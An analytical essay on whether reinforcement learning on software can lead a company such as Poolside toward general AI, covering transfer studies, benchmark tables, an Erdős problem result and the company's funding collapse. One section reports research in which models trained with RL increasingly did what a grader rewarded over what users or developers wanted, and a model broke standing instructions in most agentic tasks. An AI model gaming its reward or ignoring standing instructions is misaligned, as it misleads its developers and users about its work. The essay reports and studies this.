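RL can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and RL raises its success rate to 60% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Average success on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%. Over 64 attempts, however, the base model has a 73% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model is almost certain to solve the first and never solves the second, for an average of 50%.

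Yue and colleagues (2025) found this kind of pattern. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, RL made models better at finding correct reasoning that the base model could already produce, but didn't raise pass@k when $k$ was large. Other researchers improved models with random or even wrong rewards, which supports the same view, since a wrong reward is unlikely to teach a model new mathematics. These gains were much larger in Qwen models than in others. Cheng and colleagues also used Qwen, so the easy transfer they found into mathematics and code may be partly specific to that family.

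Liu and colleagues (2025), by contrast, reported that models discovered new strategies if RL went on for long enough, especially in areas where the base model was weak. Cheng and colleagues' results fall in between. On a mathematics competition, their 7-billion-parameter model lost its lead over the base model at 64 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would predict, but their 32-billion-parameter model never did. On the logic-grid puzzles, RL let both models solve puzzles that their base models couldn't. Cheng and colleagues also warned that pass@k changes with the settings used to generate answers, so it is only a rough measure of what a model can do.

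RL can therefore probably add ability, at least in larger models and on unfamiliar problems. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RL carried over easily to fields the model already knew from pre-training, probably by bringing out old knowledge. Where RL seemed to teach something new, the model had to practise that field directly. This is a difficulty for Poolside, which needs RL on software both to teach new skills and to carry them over to other fields.

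Better reliability could still matter a great deal. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. By improving reliability, RL on software could make long projects feasible even if it teaches the model no new ideas.

### Unwanted traits can spread too

The same training can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with an equation from evolutionary biology. A trait becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to earn higher rewards, even if the trait had nothing to do with their success. For example, if a coding model's successful attempts happened to be the overconfident ones, RL would make it more overconfident. The equation closely predicted how traits changed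 in language models during RL. The decline Poolside saw in following standing instructions during RL was also untargeted. Without training against it, the model broke such instructions in more than half of its agentic tasks.

A more serious possibility is that a model learns to pursue the reward itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, will favour strategies that work in every environment, such as working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a simplified mathematical model. If they are right, Poolside's hundreds of thousands of environments might encourage general problem solving and reward seeking for the same reason.

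The experimental evidence is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of RL, that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in RL more often did what the grader would reward. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. Neither experiment isolated coding, so they don't show whether software training is any riskier than other RL with automatic checks.

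### The distance from these experiments to AGI

Most of these models are far smaller than the ones Poolside sells, and their training was far shorter. The controlled pre-training studies used at most 2.8 billion parameters and a few hundred billion tokens, while each Laguna model trained on more than 30 trillion. Cheng and colleagues used 3,000 problems per field. Each run in *Where and What to Reward?* took less than 30 GPU-hours. *GlyphBench* (2026), which compared transfer from games, mathematics and code, trained its coding model on 100 problems. The coding model learned more slowly and erratically than the mathematics model, so a short experiment may underestimate how much training on code eventually transfers.

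Larger models could change the results in either direction. Going from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters changed Cheng and colleagues' finding about new ability on the mathematics competition, but hardly affected which fields benefited from training on others. The tests also consist mostly of short questions with known answers. They provide little evidence on whether practice on a week-long software project would help an agent with a week-long legal case, which is much closer to what Kant and Warner have in mind.

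Poolside could test this more directly by training one copy of a Laguna model with RL on software, training another with RL on an equal amount of non-software work, and leaving a third without RL. It could then give all three long professional tasks outside programming. If the software copy did best, that would be much stronger evidence of transfer than anything above, though only for the kinds of work tested.

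## What Poolside's models and the wider industry show

Poolside's models are much larger than the ones in those experiments, but Poolside changed many things at once in building them, so their scores are only weak evidence of where coding skill has carried over. The newest appears to be Laguna S 2.1, released on 21 July 2026. It has 118 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each token, so it needs little compute for its size.

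### Laguna S 2.1 against its rivals

Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives an agent long tasks to complete through a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. DeepSWE, made by the company Datacurve, has longer software engineering tasks on which partial solutions are rare, so it separates strong models more clearly than older tests do. Toolathlon Verified is broader and tests how well an agent uses many different tools. Poolside published these scores, in per cent, when it launched the model:

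| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE | Toolathlon Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | undisclosed | 88.8 | 73.0 | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8T / 50B | 88.3 | 69.0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | undisclosed | 88.0 | 70.0 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | undisclosed | 80.0 | 53.3 | 75.6 |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118B / 8B | 70.2 | 40.4 | 49.7 |
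| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | 1.6T / 49B | 64.0 | 9.0 | 55.9 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 975B / 41B | 63.8 | – | 45.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 550B / 55B | 56.4 | – | 34.3 |

S 2.1 trailed the leader by 18.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 32.6 on DeepSWE. More than three years after the founding essay, Poolside had not reached its early milestone of beating general-purpose models at software. Kant told Latent Space that the best models in the world were Fable and GPT-5.6, and that his team used other companies' models as well as its own.

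S 2.1 did well for its size, though. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Mistral Small 4 have almost the same total number of parameters as S 2.1, and they scored 38.6 and 21.4 on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max has more than 13 times as many and scored lower than S 2.1 on both coding tests.

The scores are not strictly comparable. Poolside ran S 2.1 in its own harness, while for each rival it used the highest score that the vendor, the benchmark's makers or a third party had reported. Poolside argued that using its own harness gave it no great advantage on DeepSWE, since many models reportedly do at least as well in the leaderboard's harness as in their own. But Kant said in the interview that Poolside's models do score slightly better in Poolside's harness, because most of their RL took place there. A six-point lead on Terminal-Bench may therefore mean little. The 31-point lead over DeepSeek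 on DeepSWE is much harder to attribute to these differences in testing.

Laguna XS 2.1, a smaller model pre-trained on the same data, scored 33.4 on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on DeepSWE. Poolside attributes most of S 2.1's improvement over XS 2.1 to post-training. Pengming Wang, its co-head of applied research, thought the team had taught the model better habits, such as checking its work and not claiming success too early, without necessarily making it more intelligent. But S 2.1 is also three and a half times as large, and Poolside hasn't separated the effect of size from that of training.

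Kant took Wang's observation further, arguing that most knowledge work, including accounting and law, depends on persistence. People look things up, try several approaches and abandon the ones that fail. He expects larger models to keep their advantage at the frontier of science, where combining ideas from distant fields matters more. This suggests a more plausible version of the transfer claim than the founding essay's, because an agent can learn to check its work without learning any law. But a coding agent usually has tests to check its work against. Without such a check, a persistent agent may just spend longer on a bad argument. S 2.1 already tends to think for too long before making progress, especially on competition mathematics.

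### Signs of transfer in the Laguna models

Poolside's table includes scores for five models on Toolathlon, a broader test than the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench. The models rank in the same order on both tests, except that S 2.1 and DeepSeek swap places. S 2.1 leads DeepSeek by 6.2 points on Terminal-Bench and trails it by 6.2 on Toolathlon. It also falls much further behind Muse Spark, from 9.8 points to 25.9. It still leads Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which are both several times larger.

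S 2.1 therefore uses tools well outside programming, but its strength in coding has not fully carried over. Transfer from coding could explain why the two rankings are so similar, but so could the fact that well-built models tend to be good at many things. Poolside also used a custom agent for Toolathlon and reset the test environment more often than the official procedure requires.

The smaller XS.2 shows a similar imbalance before any post-training. In the technical report, its base model leads Qwen3.5 by 29.3 to 24.4 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but trails by 53.0 to 62.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. A model can therefore be ahead in programming and well behind in general knowledge, though this comparison can't show that training on code displaced general knowledge, because the two companies used different data.

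Poolside's most striking example comes from mathematics. Erdős problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients, where $B_k$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ objects from $2k$. Erdős and three colleagues asked whether two products of these numbers, with every index different, can be equal in only finitely many ways. S 2.1 found that they can't. After 68 minutes without internet access, it had an infinite family of solutions, one for every whole number $n \geq 0$:

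$$B_{11+10n}\,B_{14+12n}\,B_{18+15n}\,B_{22+20n} = B_{12+10n}\,B_{13+12n}\,B_{17+15n}\,B_{23+20n}.$$

The equation is easy to verify. Each index on the left differs by one from an index on the right, and neighbouring coefficients have a simple ratio:

$$\frac{B_{k+1}}{B_k} = \frac{2(2k+1)}{k+1}.$$

Dividing the left side by the right leaves four such ratios or their inverses, and all their factors cancel to give 1. The hard part was finding indices for which this happens.

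OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved the problem, which had been open for 50 years, in January 2026. S 2.1 probably didn't copy that solution, because its training data ended in November 2025 and the family in its solution uses eight indices, while the published one uses six. The result is impressive for a model that fits on a desktop machine, but it is poor evidence of transfer because Poolside also trains its models on mathematics. Poolside doesn't report how many other open problems it tried.

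S 2.1's method is better evidence for the interface claim, because writing code let it experiment in a field other than software. It had no Python, so it found Perl on the machine and used it to write programs that factorized the coefficients. It then found a pattern in the results and proved that the pattern always holds.

Something similar happened when Poolside asked S 2.1 to build a simple browser engine, the part of a web browser that draws the page. The model has no vision, so it checked its work by running a real browser and comparing the two sets of images numerically. This worked because the real browser provided a correct picture, which an agent wouldn't have if asked whether a new logo looks good. Kant accepts that vision is needed and has made it the next priority, though he doesn't expect to work on audio for a long time.

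Kant's reports of good deep research and a promising legal result are harder to interpret. The harness includes a tool for fetching web pages, so S 2.1 may have practised looking things up during its coding training. The legal result is from LegalBench, which tests legal reasoning, and a model can learn a good deal about that from ordinary web text.

Kant also said that a model able to reason well can go far in an unfamiliar field if it has access to the right sources. This partly answers his own point that medical and legal knowledge would require more data. A model could look up a statute it had never memorized, but it would still need enough legal knowledge to identify the relevant one.

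One fault Poolside lists is some evidence against the transfer claim. In other companies' harnesses, S 2.1 sometimes misuses a tool that closely resembles one of Poolside's, apparently because it follows what it learned about the familiar tool instead of the description it is given. This happens even though Poolside used several harnesses in RL. The model usually corrects itself once the harness rejects the call, so the problem is more a bad habit than a missing ability. Even so, if the model has trouble with a slightly different terminal tool, its skills may not transfer well to a hospital's records system.

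### A coding model that improves its successor

Coding could also lead towards AGI without any transfer to law or medicine, if models became good enough at programming to speed up AI research. In a small example of this, Poolside put S 2.1 in an automated loop and asked it to make the company's harness faster, testing each change and keeping only those that helped. By the ninth attempt, the harness ran 5.2% faster and allocated about 71% less memory. Eleven more attempts did not make it any faster.

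Kant said S 2.1 was the first Poolside release to start contributing meaningfully to the company's own work. A slightly faster harness saves computing time, but it doesn't make the next model more intelligent. A speed benchmark also can't measure how well a model decides which experiments are worth running, which is the harder part of research.

### What the wider industry adds

Poolside was early in betting on RL for code, but Kant now says the idea is "no longer novel by far". Specialist toolmakers such as JetBrains also use it. *Mellum2.1 Gets to Work* (2026) announced the company's open model for coding agents, trained with RL in real environments. The spread of the method supports the data claim, since companies would be unlikely to keep paying for training that didn't work. But it provides little evidence about AGI, because a company that only wants to sell a coding assistant has the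 same reason to use the method.

The obvious objection to Poolside's strategy is that, as of July 2026, the strongest coding models came from companies that build general ones. In *First Code, Then AGI*, a podcast episode with the founders, Bronsdon (2025) asked whether the usual approach to AGI was missing "deep, focused specialization", but breadth evidently hadn't held the general-purpose companies back.

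Kant's defence is that a small company has to choose. Poolside had about 10,000 H200 chips, a generation behind Nvidia's newest, and every project it declined freed researchers and computing power for reasoning and long tasks. Comparing Poolside with OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore partly a comparison of budgets, and can't show that Poolside would have done better with a broader model. Vibhu, one of the Latent Space hosts, suggested Anthropic as an example of what focus can achieve, saying it concentrated on language and coding and gave much less attention to images and audio. Kant strongly agreed. But Anthropic's success supports giving coding a high priority within a general model, which is a milder strategy than mastering software first.

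The other host, swyx, raised what he called a minor objection. He said that if Poolside's goal is AGI, it should build the best model for Hermes, a harness for more general agents, rather than for its own coding tool. Kant conceded that the balance should shift over time, but said that for now, using its own harness lets the team change one thing at a time and see what improved the model. This is good experimental practice, but it probably contributes to the trouble with unfamiliar tools.

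Progress on work outside programming offers a broader check on Poolside's claim. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation, at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each succeeded on about 21%.

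Coding scores and the rate on freelance projects both rose. If coding scores had risen sharply while the freelance rate stayed near 2.5%, it would have been hard for Poolside to maintain that programming leads to much else. The interface claim may explain part of the increase on freelance projects, since an agent can produce a building plan or an animation by writing scripts that control design software.

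But the companies also trained these models on enormous amounts of text and images, and improved their general training along with their coding. Someone who thinks scale and broad data drive progress would have predicted the same rise. Only a controlled comparison could distinguish the two explanations, and no company has published one for a model of that size.

### What became of Poolside

Poolside intended to fund the later steps of its plan with revenue from software, but building frontier models required far more money than it had. In late 2025 it was raising $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. It had commitments for more than half of the $2 billion, Dataconomy reported, citing Bloomberg, and Nvidia was considering investing up to $1 billion.

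The founders later explained what went wrong in a letter to investors, which TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* describes. Poolside had six weeks to find $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, due to come online in January 2026. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. The founders believed 10,000 to 20,000 of those chips would have been enough for a model to rival frontier models.

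Poolside's plans for a huge data centre in Texas also ran into trouble. According to LabIndex, an unofficial index of AI companies, the cloud company CoreWeave gave up a 15-year lease there after Poolside fell behind schedule, and the funding round collapsed in April 2026. LabIndex also cites a Financial Times report that investors doubted Poolside could "credibly train models that compete" with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Poolside trained S 2.1 in May 2026 on 4,096 older chips.

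In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion for a licence to the Model Factory, the software Poolside uses to build and test its models. The licence is non-exclusive, so Poolside can also license it to others. Nvidia also agreed to offer jobs to 109 employees and to invest $1 billion in what remained of Poolside, valuing it at $12 billion before the investment. Kant had said a month earlier that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers made S 2.1, so the offers must have covered most of the people who could build another such model. The engineers would work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, according to *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean news story based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

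The three founders stayed and insisted in the letter that the deal was neither an acquisition nor a purchase of the company's staff. They planned to pass the $6 billion on to investors by the end of 2027. TNW described the letter as an account of why Poolside had stopped building frontier models. Poolside had begun a 39-day training run for a larger Laguna model in July. The run should have ended around the time of the deal, but Poolside doesn't appear to have released the model. A company that Poolside spun out in January is still building a data centre in Texas. The founders told investors that they were "not ready to share the updated vision", and they don't seem to have announced a new plan by early December.

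The deal was very good for investors, but it is almost no evidence about AGI, because Nvidia bought a system for training models that would be just as useful to a company that didn't believe Poolside's thesis. Nvidia hasn't explained the price, and at least one reporter who covered the deal found it unclear why the fee was so high. The lost cluster doesn't count against the thesis either, because being right about how to reach AGI wouldn't be enough to raise $2 billion in six weeks.

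The sequencing claim differs because it was partly about money. Early revenue from software may well have helped larger companies expand into other fields. But it didn't do so for Poolside, which depended on outside investors for its next cluster and stopped before the third step of its plan.

The founders' letter also makes software look less attractive as a foundation. The founders now expect open models to make human-level ability a cheap commodity, and software and accounting to become "a low margin commodity" along with it. They see more lasting value in problems such as curing cancer, where progress depends on physical experiments. Unlike in software, an answer there may take years of laboratory work and trials, and even an AI that had mastered programming would have to wait for it.
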